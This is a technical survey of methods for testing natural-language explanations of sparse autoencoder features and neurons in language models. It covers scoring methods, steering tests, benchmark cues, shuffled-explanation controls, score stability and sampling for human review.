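The explanation "the word stop" fits both "please don't stop the music" and "wait at the next bus stop" equally well, so a judge using it should score about 0.5 over many such pairs. The explanation "stop after don't or won't" fits only the first window, so the score should be close to 1. McCann's formula gives no credit for ties, so a judge that assigns 0.9 to both windows would score 0 instead of 0.5. Counting each tie as half a success fixes this.

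With McCann's suggested values of k = 8 and m = 4, the judge compares 32 pairs, or 64 windows. McCann estimates that this takes roughly 32 times as much computation as a detection score, but this seems to treat a detection score as a single call. A detection test on 100 windows takes 20 calls with five windows each. A rough calculation from the token counts of Paulo and colleagues suggests that judging 64 windows one at a time would use about 2.4 times as many input tokens as that test. The result would still be imprecise, because with 32 pairs, an explanation that cannot separate the features at all could easily score anywhere from 0.33 to 0.67.

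The choice of neighbours may matter more than the cost. If the "don't stop" and "bus stop" features rarely fire in the same window, their Jaccard similarity is close to zero, and the procedure will not compare them. A tester worried about shared labels should also include features with similar explanations or similar decoder directions. McCann acknowledges that the scores will depend on this choice. The paper proposes the method but does not run it on a dictionary, so it does not show what a typical explanation would score.

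McCann also suggests a correction that needs less computation, which divides the detection score by the number of features with the same label. This lowers the scores of true labels that many features share. A detection score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would fall to 0.009, while a wrong label that no other feature has would keep its chance score of 0.5. Rewording one of the shared labels as "nouns in the plural" would restore its full score. It is better to report the detection score unchanged, alongside the number of features that share the label.

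### Early tests of GPT-4's neuron explanations

Even an explanation that fits only one feature may not predict the feature's effect on the model. In 2023, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons against both the neurons' activations and their effects on the model.

For the test against activations, which the paper calls the observational mode, the researchers randomly sampled 300 neurons whose explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each explanation and wrote a sentence around each one. Precision was the share of these sentences that activated the neuron. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the text fitted the explanation.

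Precision averaged 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. One neuron explained as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. These explanations all had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and higher scores within that range did not go with higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1). However, such a narrow range makes a correlation hard to detect.

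The intervention mode swaps activations between two inputs. For example, the model reads "The year after 2023 is" with one neuron set to the value it had on "The year after 2000 is". If that neuron represents the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001. The researchers chose four kinds of concept (numbers, verbs, times and locations) that cover 27% of all the explanations. For each kind, they ranked neurons by how confidently GPT-4's explanations linked them to the concept, swapped the activations of a growing share of them, and counted how often the model gave the expected answer. The tasks included converting units, changing verb tense and naming capital cities.

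Neurons selected by their explanations did about as well as randomly selected ones on most tasks, and better only for numbers. Neurons whose activations closely tracked the relevant words did far better than both. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by that measure accounted for 80% of the effect.

The swaps could change answers when the researchers picked suitable neurons, so an insensitive test doesn't fully explain the failure. But they found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the answer. The results are strong evidence that the explanations were a poor guide to where the model stores a concept, but weaker evidence about any particular explanation. They also concern neurons, whereas an SAE feature combines many neurons into one direction.

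### Scoring the effect of an intervention

Paulo and colleagues developed intervention scoring to test explanations of how a feature affects the model's output. For each feature, they collect 40 prompts and cut each one off at the first token on which the feature fires. The explainer gets ten of these prompts, with lists of the tokens that amplifying the feature made more likely, and summarises what the feature promotes. On each of the other 30 prompts, the model generates up to eight tokens with the feature amplified and up to eight without amplification.

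The scorer, a small Llama model, reads each text followed by the words "The above passage contains an amplified amount of", and calculates the probability that the explanation z comes next. The score is

S = E[log p(z | amplified text)] − E[log p(z | ordinary text)],

where E is the average over prompts. If the explanation "fruits and vegetables" has a probability of 0.02 after an amplified text and 0.005 after an ordinary one, that prompt contributes ln 4, or about 1.4. An explanation that is likely after any text gains nothing, because its general likelihood cancels out.

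A strong enough intervention can make the model repeat one word, which is trivially easy to explain. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions of equal strength, measured as the average KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the intervention:

KL = Σ p log(p/p′).

Here p is a token's original probability, p′ is its probability after the intervention, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. For each feature, the researchers search for the amplification that brings this average within 10% of a target.

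Explanations of trained SAE features scored higher than both explanations of random features and explanations shuffled between features, which supports the method. Scores were also higher in later layers. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. The fuzzing scores rated explanations written from activating text, while the intervention scores rated explanations written from changes in output. The correlation therefore doesn't show that explanations with good fuzzing scores predict effects badly. It suggests that features with easily described inputs tend to have effects that are slightly harder to describe. Because the method uses only eight new tokens, it may miss effects that develop over a longer answer.

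### Explanations written from the output

Gur-Arieh and colleagues test whether an explanation matches what the model writes, and compare two ways of writing explanations from outputs. Their first method, VocabProj, runs the feature's decoder direction v through the model's last step, which turns activations into a score for every token:

w = W · LayerNorm(v).

W is the matrix that produces the token scores, and LayerNorm is the rescaling the model applies just before it. The explainer receives the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest. This calculation takes one matrix multiplication, but it leaves out what later layers do to the feature. TokenChange includes the later layers. It fixes the feature at a high value on 32 random prompts, averages the change in each token's score, and gives the explainer the 20 tokens with the highest average change and the 20 with the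 lowest.

To test an explanation, Gur-Arieh and colleagues amplify the feature at four strengths while the model continues three open-ended prompts such as "I think". They do the same for two other features chosen at random. GPT-4o mini then reads the explanation and all three sets of 12 texts and picks the set that fits the explanation. The table shows how often it picked correctly for SAE features from the residual stream (the running sum of activations that each layer adds to) of Gemma 2 2B.

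| Source of the explanation | Correct picks |
|---|---|
| Activating examples | 49.2% |
| VocabProj | 56.5% |
| TokenChange | 54.9% |
| Best combination of sources | about 66% |
| Chance | 33.3% |

Some of the correct picks are lucky guesses. If the judge either recognises the right set or guesses at random, a success rate of 49% means that it recognised the set for 24% of features. The best combination raises the share recognised to about 49%. The combinations also beat the usual explanations at predicting which text activates a feature, so including output information need not make an explanation less accurate about inputs.

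One attempt is not enough to validate an explanation, because a useless one passes a third of the time. Three correct picks in a row, with new texts and new rivals each time, would happen by chance only 4% of the time. Rivals chosen at random are also easy to rule out. "Plural nouns" could pass against a feature about cooking and another about France even if 100 other features deserved the same label. Using similar features as rivals would test for shared labels and wrong effects at the same time.

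Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the input-based and VocabProj descriptions of 100 features, using descriptions that passed both the input and output tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For 23% they covered different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23% the output description was more general. For the remaining 13%, the descriptions had no clear relation. One feature, for example, fired on political events and milestones but promoted words for days, weeks and months. Both descriptions can be right, and someone who sees only one would misjudge what the feature is good for.

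### Why firing is a weak guide to steering

A feature can detect something in the input without directly promoting related words in the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two roles separately, using the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the highest-ranked token from the list. If its probability is p, its rank r and the vocabulary size V, the score is the rise in

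(1 − r/V) p.

Few features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in early layers tended to have high input scores, while those in the last third of the layers tended to have high output scores. One early feature fired on forms of "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but amplifying it had no useful effect until the model began repeating "school". Amplifying a later feature, which had an input score of 0, made the model write fluent sentences about hair.

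The output score helps to choose features for steering, but the headline improvement of two to three times depends on the baseline. On AxBench, which rates steered text from 0 to 2, filtering by output score raised the average from 0.29 to 0.55 in one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 in another, or 1.9 and 1.2 times the scores of the researchers' own unfiltered features. The larger figures come from comparing the filtered features with the results AxBench's creators published.

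Amplifying a feature may also affect its neighbours, the features with similar decoder directions. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) illustrates this with two features that can make a model refuse requests. The one with many close neighbours causes refusals at a much lower steering strength than the isolated one. A strong effect at a given strength may therefore come partly from neighbouring features.

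A feature's effect can also change with the context. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed one feature at a time from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, in up to 64 contexts per feature, and recorded how every token's score changed. They examined 10,632 features from three dictionaries that a selection method had linked to facts about which country a city is in. Only 25 of these features changed the scores in a consistent direction when removed.

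The figure was 3 out of 239 for features that were active when the model copied words, followed rules given in the prompt or translated. Yet removing nine of these features together cut accuracy on one task from 100% to 18%, while removing nine similarly active features left it at 94% on average.

A feature that helps the model copy an earlier word should promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. "Copies an earlier word" could explain this effect well, but a fixed list of promoted tokens, such as the one VocabProj produces, could not. The low counts are therefore stronger evidence against simple steering directions than against accurate explanations. They also come from one layer of one model and depend on strict cut-offs.

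Steering at a single strength can even seem to confirm an incomplete label. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a Gemma feature whose strongest examples were statements such as "as an AI". When they suppressed it, the share of answers with such disclaimers fell from 97% to 61%, as the label predicts. But the share written in a collective "we" voice rose from 6% to 100%, which the label does not predict. Counting only disclaimers would have missed this larger change.

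This result comes from one feature tested on three prompts. A similar switch in a Qwen model was fully coherent in only a minority of answers, and a search through that model's top 50 features found no other clear case. Standard checks for loops and very short answers also detected no breakdown in some settings where word variety had fallen to about a third of normal. An effect test should therefore also measure whether the text remains varied and coherent.

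There is evidence that labels from inputs can predict effects when researchers choose them carefully. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched features to the tags that users had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They scored the matches with a form of F1 and found that amplifying the selected features often produced text about the labelled subject. On AxBench, adding a filter based on the output score brought SAE steering close to LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method, though still behind prompting. They kept only the 50 best matches from each run, so the result shows that well-matched features can work, but not how well the average label predicts effects.

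### Matching the test to the use

Someone who only wants to know what text a feature responds to does not need an effect test. But using an explanation to steer a model, or to remove or monitor a feature, requires evidence about that use.

A steering test should cover the strengths and kinds of prompt that the user plans to use. A useful control is a random direction that changes the activations by the same amount. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that suppressing three related Qwen features together produced placeholder text in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions of matching size, so the size of the change alone did not explain the damage. Even successful steering supports only a limited claim. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) distinguishes being able to change a model's behaviour from showing that the model itself uses the concept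 as a variable in its computation.

To test removal, the tester should set the feature to zero on text where it normally fires, since amplifying it shows what it can do at unusual values, not what the model loses without it. The tester should compare the result with the effect of removing other features that are about as active. If several features share the explanation, the tester should also remove them together. Suppressing any one of the three Qwen features at the same setting left recipes and repair instructions intact, apparently because the others could compensate.

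Monitoring does not change the model, so an alarm for a type of input mainly needs good recall and precision. Shared explanations still matter, because if ten features have the label "requests for weapons", an alarm on one of them will miss any request that activates only the other nine. An alarm meant to warn of what the model is about to write also needs a test of whether the feature's activity predicts that output.

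## Checking that a score measures the explanation

A test of an explanation usually produces a score, which can be high or low for reasons unrelated to the explanation. The test items may contain clues to the answers, or a new random draw of windows might have produced a different score. A low score may also come from a feature that nobody could explain. Each of these problems has a control, and most of the controls take little effort to run.

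### Items that give away their answers

In December 2026, Chen asked how well one could score on public test sets without reading any explanations. An explanation-free rule answers test items using details of how they were built, such as the number of marked tokens or their positions in the window. If such a rule matches a language-model scorer on the same items, the scorer's result alone is not evidence about the explanation.

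The main data are 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, for 500 random features from one layer of GPT-2 small. Each run has twenty text windows where the feature fires and five where it doesn't, all with some tokens marked.

In a firing window, Neuronpedia's code marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the window's highest. A silent window has no activations, so the code marks n randomly chosen tokens, where n is the average number of firing tokens per firing window, rounded up. This average includes tokens below the 30% threshold, so silent windows usually get more marks than firing windows.

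Suppose the invented "stop" feature fires at 10 on "stop" and at 2 on the next word. The code marks only "stop" in each firing window, but it counts two firing tokens, so it puts two marks in each silent window. Anyone can get every item right by answering "yes" to one mark and "no" to two. In the real runs, silent windows averaged 3.6 marks and firing windows averaged 1.9.

Chen's count rule answers "yes" unless the number of marks equals n. Its balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language-model scorers, which had read the explanations. The rule requires n, which the code calculates from activations that the scorers never see. Chen therefore tried a second rule that uses only the marks in the run and answers "yes" when a window has fewer marks than the window with the most marks. This rule reached 0.905. Because Chen had found it after looking at the data, a fairer test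 was to fix the rule and apply it to 500 new features, where it scored 0.902 and the scorers 0.844. On 27 runs for Gemma 2 2B, the rule that uses n scored 0.981, compared with the scorers' 0.794, but the rule without n was not clearly better than the scorers.

Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the pipeline's code. The code also reproduced the stored order of the items in all 2,030 runs checked, which is good evidence that the rebuilt marks are right.

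There is a simple limit on what any rule of this kind can achieve. Let A be the set of mark patterns to which a rule answers "yes", and let P₊(A) and P₋(A) be the shares of firing and silent windows with such patterns. The rule's balanced accuracy is

½ [P₊(A) + 1 − P₋(A)] = ½ [1 + P₊(A) − P₋(A)].

If marks follow the same distribution in both kinds of window, P₊(A) equals P₋(A) for every A, and no rule based on marks can have an accuracy above 0.5. An accuracy of 0.969 means P₊(A) and P₋(A) differ by 0.94.

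Other public test sets have similar cues. The table gives balanced accuracies for fuzzing and Pearson correlations for simulation.

| Test set | Explanation-free rule | Rule's score | Language model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, fuzzing | "Yes" unless the window has n marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, fuzzing | "Yes" if the middle token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia windows, simulation | Predict 1 on the middle token and 0 elsewhere | 0.720 | 0.386 (Llama 3.1 8B) |
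| OpenAI's neurons, simulation | Predict 1 throughout the first five fragments and 0 elsewhere | 0.227 | 0.160 (GPT-4) |

The middle token is informative because Neuronpedia centers most of its GPT-2 windows on the highest activation, so 91% of firing windows peak on the ninth of 17 tokens. The marks in silent windows almost never fall there, partly because the code restarts its random-number generator from the same seed for each run. If the marks' positions were freshly drawn, the middle-token rule would score 0.880. The Gemma windows are longer and can peak anywhere, so the rule scores close to chance on them.

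OpenAI's files for the neurons studied by Bills and colleagues list the five strongest fragments first. GPT-4 cannot have used this order because it did not see it. The result shows how much of the correlation depends only on telling strong fragments from random ones. A prediction that gives every token its fragment's true average activation scores 0.288, also without identifying any individual token.

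EleutherAI's current code no longer centres windows, which removes the position cue from simulation, but it adds a position cue to fuzzing. The code marks every silent window at the same position, while only 4% of firing windows have a mark there. A rule that checks only that position scores 0.978. SAEBench, a widely used set of SAE benchmarks, shows its windows without marks, so it doesn't have this cue.

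### Whether scorers use the cues

Even if a cue could produce a high score, the model may not have relied on it. Chen looked at firing windows in which the middle token has no mark. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted these 24 percentage points less often than other firing windows from the same run. This is consistent with the model relying partly on position, though such windows may also be harder to judge. For Llama 3.1 70B, the difference was only 4 points and could be due to chance. Neither model seemed to use the number of marks.

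A more direct test is to remove the cue and score again. Chen gave each silent window the mark positions of a firing window of the same length and left the text and explanation unchanged. The count rule's score fell from 0.969 to 0.499. Llama 3.1 70B had scored 0.861 on the original items when Chen ran it locally, and its score changed by only 0.001. Gemma 3 27B scored slightly higher without the cue. This suggests that the Llama scores did not depend on the marks, even though a rule that only counts marks could have scored higher.

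The cues also matter less if they affect all features or dictionaries equally. Paulo and colleagues published a fuzzing gap of 0.03 between two Gemma dictionaries of different sizes. When Chen matched the marks, the gap measured by a local scorer changed by 0.004, much less than the published gap. However, that scorer had not reproduced the published gap, so the result shows only that the marks had little effect on Chen's own comparison.

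Chen compared individual features' simulation scores on Neuronpedia's centred windows with their scores on freshly cut ones. The two sets of scores ranked 49 features similarly (Spearman correlation 0.73). A test designed in advance did not show that the position cue had changed the ranking. That test may miss real problems, since it detected nothing in trials where Chen planted a position cue in real data. However, the planted cue raised the scores but hardly changed their order, so there was little change in ranking to detect.

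The evidence therefore gives no reason to reject published rankings, but it undermines using a fixed passing score. A fuzzing score of 0.84 on these items is not enough to validate an explanation when counting marks alone scores 0.97.

### Shuffled explanations

The most general control is to score each feature's items again with an explanation written for a different feature. The windows, marks and order stay the same, so the score keeps any credit that comes from them and loses only the credit that depends on having the right explanation.

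Chen ran this control on 64-token windows built to avoid the position cue, with the highest activation able to fall anywhere in them. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among listed answers instead of writing text. Its simulation score over 49 features averaged 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The real explanation scored higher for 46 of the features. Llama 3.1 8B scored lower with the real explanations, at 0.194, but also fell to near zero (0.019) with shuffled ones.

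Some scorers fail the control. On OpenAI's neurons, two open models of the same type as Jev had about the same score, close to zero, with real and shuffled explanations. A small model that Chen trained on Neuronpedia's windows is more worrying because its score looked good. It scored 0.526 on new features, but the same model trained without explanations scored 0.438, or 83% of that. Researchers who train a scorer on such data could mistake what it has learned about the windows for an ability to use explanations.

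Chen combines the two controls into one criterion. Let S be the best score of any explanation-free rule, chosen in advance and applied to the same items. A score is evidence about the explanation only if

score(real explanation) > S and score(shuffled explanation) ≤ S.

An explanation can meet both conditions and still be too broad. "The word stop" will easily score higher than a counting rule or a shuffled explanation about French cities, because it describes part of what the feature responds to. A stricter control uses the explanation of a similar feature, such as one for "bus stop". If the score barely drops, the original explanation identifies a family of features rather than this one.

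Chen also recommends four changes to standard practice:

- report the best explanation-free rule beside every score;
- cut windows at random offsets, and put the usual opening marker in front of the text when recording activations;
- draw the marks in silent windows from the same distribution as those in firing windows;
- report how much of a simulation score comes from differences within windows.

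The opening marker is the special token at the start of every text used to train GPT-2's SAE. When Chen left it out, the recomputed activations had a median correlation of 0.08 with Neuronpedia's, compared with 0.98 when it was included. Without the marker, most of the SAE's activity falls on the first word of each window, so even a perfect explanation would fail when tested against those activations.

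The last recommendation relies on splitting the correlation into two parts:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂.

Here r_w is the correlation between true and predicted activations after subtracting each window's average, and r_b is the correlation between the averages themselves. The square of η is the share of the variation in true activations that lies between windows, and η̂ is defined the same way for the predictions. Of Jev's score of 0.331, the within-window part contributes 0.285 and the between-window part 0.045, so most of the score comes from picking out the right tokens within a window. An explanation that identifies only the topic of the strong windows could raise only the between-window part.

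### Scores that change from run to run

Even a scorer that uses the explanation may give a different score when the test is repeated. Van der Ben and colleagues measured this variation in July 2026 for simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity (one of the FADE measures). They used SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and changed one part of the pipeline at a time, including the random draw of examples, the explainer and the wording of the explanation.

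They summarise the results with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

ICC = between-feature variance / (between-feature variance + within-feature variance).

If each feature's score stays the same from run to run, the ICC is 1. If the features' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, and repeated scores of the same feature do too, the ICC is 0.5. A value near zero means that a feature's score on one run is almost no help in predicting its score on the next. Estimates can fall slightly below zero by chance, or when scores of the same feature differ more than scores of different features.

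The table gives the ICC for Pythia first and Apertus second. The last column compares the overlap between two draws' ten highest-scoring features with the overlap expected by chance.

| Score | New random draw | New explainer | Explanation reworded | Top-ten overlap across draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.8× / 1.0× |
| Detection | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 2.1× / 1.0× |
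| Fuzzing | 0.35 / 0.16 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 6.2× / 4.5× |
| Purity | −0.01 / −0.08 | 0.48 / 0.29 | 0.65 / 0.85 | 1.7× / 2.2× |

Each explanation was generated from ten examples drawn at random from a feature's 100 strongest. The wording often changed too little to account for the changes in score. For one Pythia feature, all five explanations were about algebraic equations and variable assignments, yet their simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Their detection scores were all 0.65.

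Part of the problem seems to be specific to this experiment. The average simulation score over all features changed sharply between draws, and it did so in the same way for both models:

| | Draw 0 | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |

Luck in choosing examples cannot explain this, because it should largely cancel out over the 239 Pythia features, leaving averages that differ by a few hundredths, and it should not affect two models in the same way. A more likely cause is something that was the same for every feature in a draw, such as the order of the test texts. Purity shows the same pattern. The ICC used for draws counts a shift shared by all features as disagreement, so it understates how consistent individual features are. But a shared shift does not change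 rankings, so it cannot explain why the top-ten lists for simulation overlapped no more than expected by chance.

Two other details limit how far the results apply. The simulation prompt calls for one number per text, whereas the usual method predicts a value for every token. Fuzzing scores also averaged only 0.51 to 0.57, where 0.5 is chance, so there was little difference between features for any test to measure. The scorers in Neuronpedia's runs did much better.

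Van der Ben and colleagues propose checking that such scores are stable before interpreting them. The researcher repeats the evaluation several times, changing only one factor, preferably the random draw. The scores pass if the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is at least 0.5 and the top-ranked features overlap at least twice as much as they would by chance. Passing is a minimum condition and does not show that the scores are valid.

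The overlap threshold is very lenient. With 239 features, two random lists of ten share 0.4 features on average, so twice chance is less than one shared feature. Someone who plans to use the ten best-explained features should require much more overlap.

Averaging over several draws helps if the ICC is above zero. If one draw has an ICC of ρ and the draws are independent, the average of m draws has an ICC of

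mρ / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

For detection, reaching 0.5 would take five draws on Pythia and 14 on Apertus. If ρ is zero, no number of draws is enough. A researcher validating an existing explanation should keep its wording fixed and draw only new test windows, because otherwise the average measures the feature and the explainer together.

A stability check will not detect the cues that Chen found. Neuronpedia's code adds extra marks to silent windows in every run, so repeated runs will agree whether or not the scorer reads the explanation. The middle-token prediction could even pass the check, because it scores higher on features that fire on a single token than on those that fire on several, and this difference would persist from draw to draw.

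Averages over many features are far more stable than scores for single features. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran SAEBench's explanation test five times on one Gemma dictionary with different random seeds. The average score was 0.839, with a standard deviation s of 0.004. For two dictionaries tested once each, Chanin calculates the smallest difference that is reliable at the 95% level as

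2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s = 0.016,

where 2.78 is the critical value for a standard deviation estimated from five runs. A difference of 0.03 between dictionary averages would therefore be more than seed noise, while a difference of 0.03 between two features would mean very little.

A score with low noise may still fail to distinguish similar dictionaries. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design three times each and found that the explanation score did not reliably tell the variants apart, because it differed too much between training runs and between checkpoints of the same run.

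### Scores from random networks

Researchers often take a high average score as evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned. To test this, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the results. The models had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and some versions kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input. The researchers then explained 100 features per SAE and scored the explanations by fuzzing.

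In many settings, the random models scored about as well as the trained ones, particularly among the larger models. The gap was wider in the smallest. As a negative control, Heap and colleagues also replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with fresh random noise every time the token appeared. Scores fell close to chance, as they should when the features have no consistent relation to the text. This also suggests that the scores did not come only from how the items were constructed.

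A random network can produce features with true explanations because it treats the same token consistently. If "stop" always enters the network as the same vector, an SAE can learn a feature that fires on it, and "the word stop" will describe that feature correctly. An explanation that scores high on a random model can therefore be true and still describe a property of the input text that the network preserved without learning anything.

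Heap and colleagues looked for this difference by measuring how widely each feature's activity is spread over different tokens. With pᵢ as token i's share of the feature's total activation in its strongest examples, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

A feature that fires on one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In the random models, it tended to be lower and did not show this rise, so their features mostly remained tied to one or a few tokens. Entropy therefore showed a difference that the fuzzing scores did not show, although it is only an indirect measure of abstraction, since a feature that fires on unrelated tokens also scores high.

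Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE. In one baseline, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A detection-style test used 50 firing windows and 50 random silent ones for each of 200 features. The baseline's features scored an average of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a normal SAE.

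This baseline is only partly random, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, and the encoder, which decides when each feature fires, could learn freely. A baseline with a frozen random encoder is a better test of whether explanations depend on learned firing patterns, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. Random silent windows also make the test easy for broad explanations, which may help hide differences between the SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the metrics, not as a verdict against SAEs.

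Another way to check a metric is to see whether it improves as an SAE trains. Chanin found that two SAEBench metrics, both based on removing features and measuring the effect on simple classifiers, got worse with training when 500 features were removed at a time, and recommends against using either. In the same audit, Chanin tested several metrics on artificial data whose true features were known, but could not include explanation scores because artificial features have no natural-language meaning to explain. The audit therefore did not test whether average explanation scores are related to the recovery of true features.

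Random baselines matter most for claims about what a model has learned or how good a dictionary is. Someone who only wants to know when a particular feature fires can use a correct explanation whether or not training produced the pattern.

### Telling a bad explanation from an unexplainable feature

Meng and colleagues read each feature's examples to tell whether the explanation was bad or the feature had no pattern. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) developed a similar check for SAE features, called intruder detection, that gives a measurable result.

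The judge, a person or a language model, sees five windows of 32 tokens. Four activate the feature at a similar strength, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one. The judge has to pick the intruder without seeing an explanation. For the invented "stop" feature, four windows would contain "don't stop" or "won't stop", and the fifth might be about painting a kitchen. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

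In the preprint *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) did the task themselves for 105 features from a small language model and were right 64% of the time, or 78% for the strongest examples. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the features in much the same order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.83. The choice of judge matters, because Llama 3.1 8B got only 27% right and agreed less well with people.

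With 50 trials per feature, a judge who guesses will usually score between about 10% and 30%. If the judge scores well above that range, the examples have something recognisable in common. Comparing the judge's score with the explanation's score helps in deciding what to do next.

| Intruder detection | Explanation's score | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The explanation captures at least part of a real pattern, but may be too broad |
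| High | Low | The explanation or the scorer is at fault, so a rewrite may help |
| Low | Low | No pattern is visible in the examples, so a new explanation of the inputs is unlikely to help |
| Low | High | The items may contain a cue, or four examples may be too few to show the pattern |

Intruder detection needs its own rule that doesn't use the explanation. Paulo and Belrose mark random tokens in the intruder, using the average number of marks in the other windows, rounded down. But features often fire on neighbouring tokens, while random marks tend to be scattered, so a judge might find the intruder from the pattern of marks alone. Copying the mark positions from another window where the feature fires would remove this cue.

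### An order for the controls

The first two controls require no language model calls, and if either fails, the later results are hard to interpret. At 2024 prices for Llama 70B, one detection run on 500 features costs about $3, so shuffling explanations and repeating draws on a sample of that size are also affordable.

1. Recompute activations for some stored windows and confirm that they match the records. If they don't, check the opening marker and the amount of preceding text.
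2. Apply explanation-free rules based on the number and position of marks, the position of the peak and the order of the items. If any rule does clearly better than chance, rebuild the items with random offsets, matched marks and a separate random order for each feature.
3. Score the same items with shuffled explanations, then with explanations borrowed from similar features. A high score in the first case points to a fault in the items or the scorer, and in the second to an explanation that is too broad.
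4. Keep the explanations fixed and repeat the scoring on at least five draws of test windows. Report the ICC and the number of features that stay in the top group, and average over more draws if decisions depend on individual scores.
5. Run intruder detection on features with low scores before rewriting their explanations.
6. For claims about what the model has learned, repeat the whole procedure on a model with random weights. For claims about the SAE, repeat it on an SAE with a frozen random encoder.

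## Choosing which features people review

People still need to check scores that pass these controls, but they can read only a small share of the explanations. At two minutes per feature, reviewing 400 features from a dictionary of 100,000 takes about 13 hours. Which 400 to choose depends on whether the researcher wants to estimate how many explanations are wrong or to find wrong ones and fix them.

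### Estimating errors and finding them

Suppose 8,500 of the 100,000 explanations are wrong, and an automatic test has flagged 10,000 of them. Of the flagged explanations, 4,000 (40%) are wrong, as are 4,500 (5%) of the other 90,000. The researcher knows the size of each group but not its error rate. The table shows the average result of each way of allocating 400 reviews.

| Features reviewed | Wrong explanations found | Share of reviews | Estimate for the dictionary | Typical sampling error |
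|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 at random | 34 | 8.5% | 8.5% | 1.4 points |
| 80 flagged, 320 others | 48 | 12% | 8.5% | 1.2 points |
| 200 flagged, 200 others | 90 | 22.5% | 8.5% | 1.4 points |
| 400 flagged | 160 | 40% | none | – |

Reviewers find 90 wrong explanations with the even split, compared with 34 in the random sample, and the estimate of the error rate is about as precise. The even split's raw error rate of 22.5% is far higher than the dictionary's, but weighting each group's error rate by its share of the dictionary corrects this: 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 5% = 8.5%. Reviewing only flagged features finds the most errors but gives no information about the other 90,000 features, which have more than half of the wrong explanations.

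Splitting the sample evenly loses little precision if the flag turns out to be useless. If both groups had an error rate of 8.5%, the split would still give a correct estimate on average, with a sampling error of 1.8 points instead of the 1.4 from a simple random sample. A simple random sample also has the advantage of not requiring a theory about where the errors are.

Researchers have to decide which features to include before drawing a sample. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports the share of "live" features that are interpretable, excluding features that never fired in 100,000 inputs. If 10% of a dictionary's features are dead and 80% of the live ones are interpretable, the share for the whole dictionary is 72%.

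The choice of sample also depends on whether every feature should count equally. Someone who looks up the features active on a sentence will see common features more often than rare ones. Suppose 1,000 common features account for half of all firing and have a 30% error rate, while the other 99,000 have a 5% error rate. Then 5.25% of all the explanations are wrong, but 17.5% of the ones this person sees are wrong. To estimate the second figure, the researcher should draw features in proportion to how often they fire.

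### Grouping features before sampling

The machine score is the most obvious basis for strata, because every feature has one and studies have compared scores with human ratings. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, evaluated an agent that explains what activates a feature, what the feature promotes in the output, and how the two are connected. A language model scores the explanation of the connection from 1 to 5. For human review, they chose 40 features from several layers with low, middle and high scores. The scores had Spearman correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with two researchers' ratings. A sample spread over the score range contains more very good and very bad explanations than a random one, which tends to raise the correlation, so these figures may not hold for the whole dictionary.

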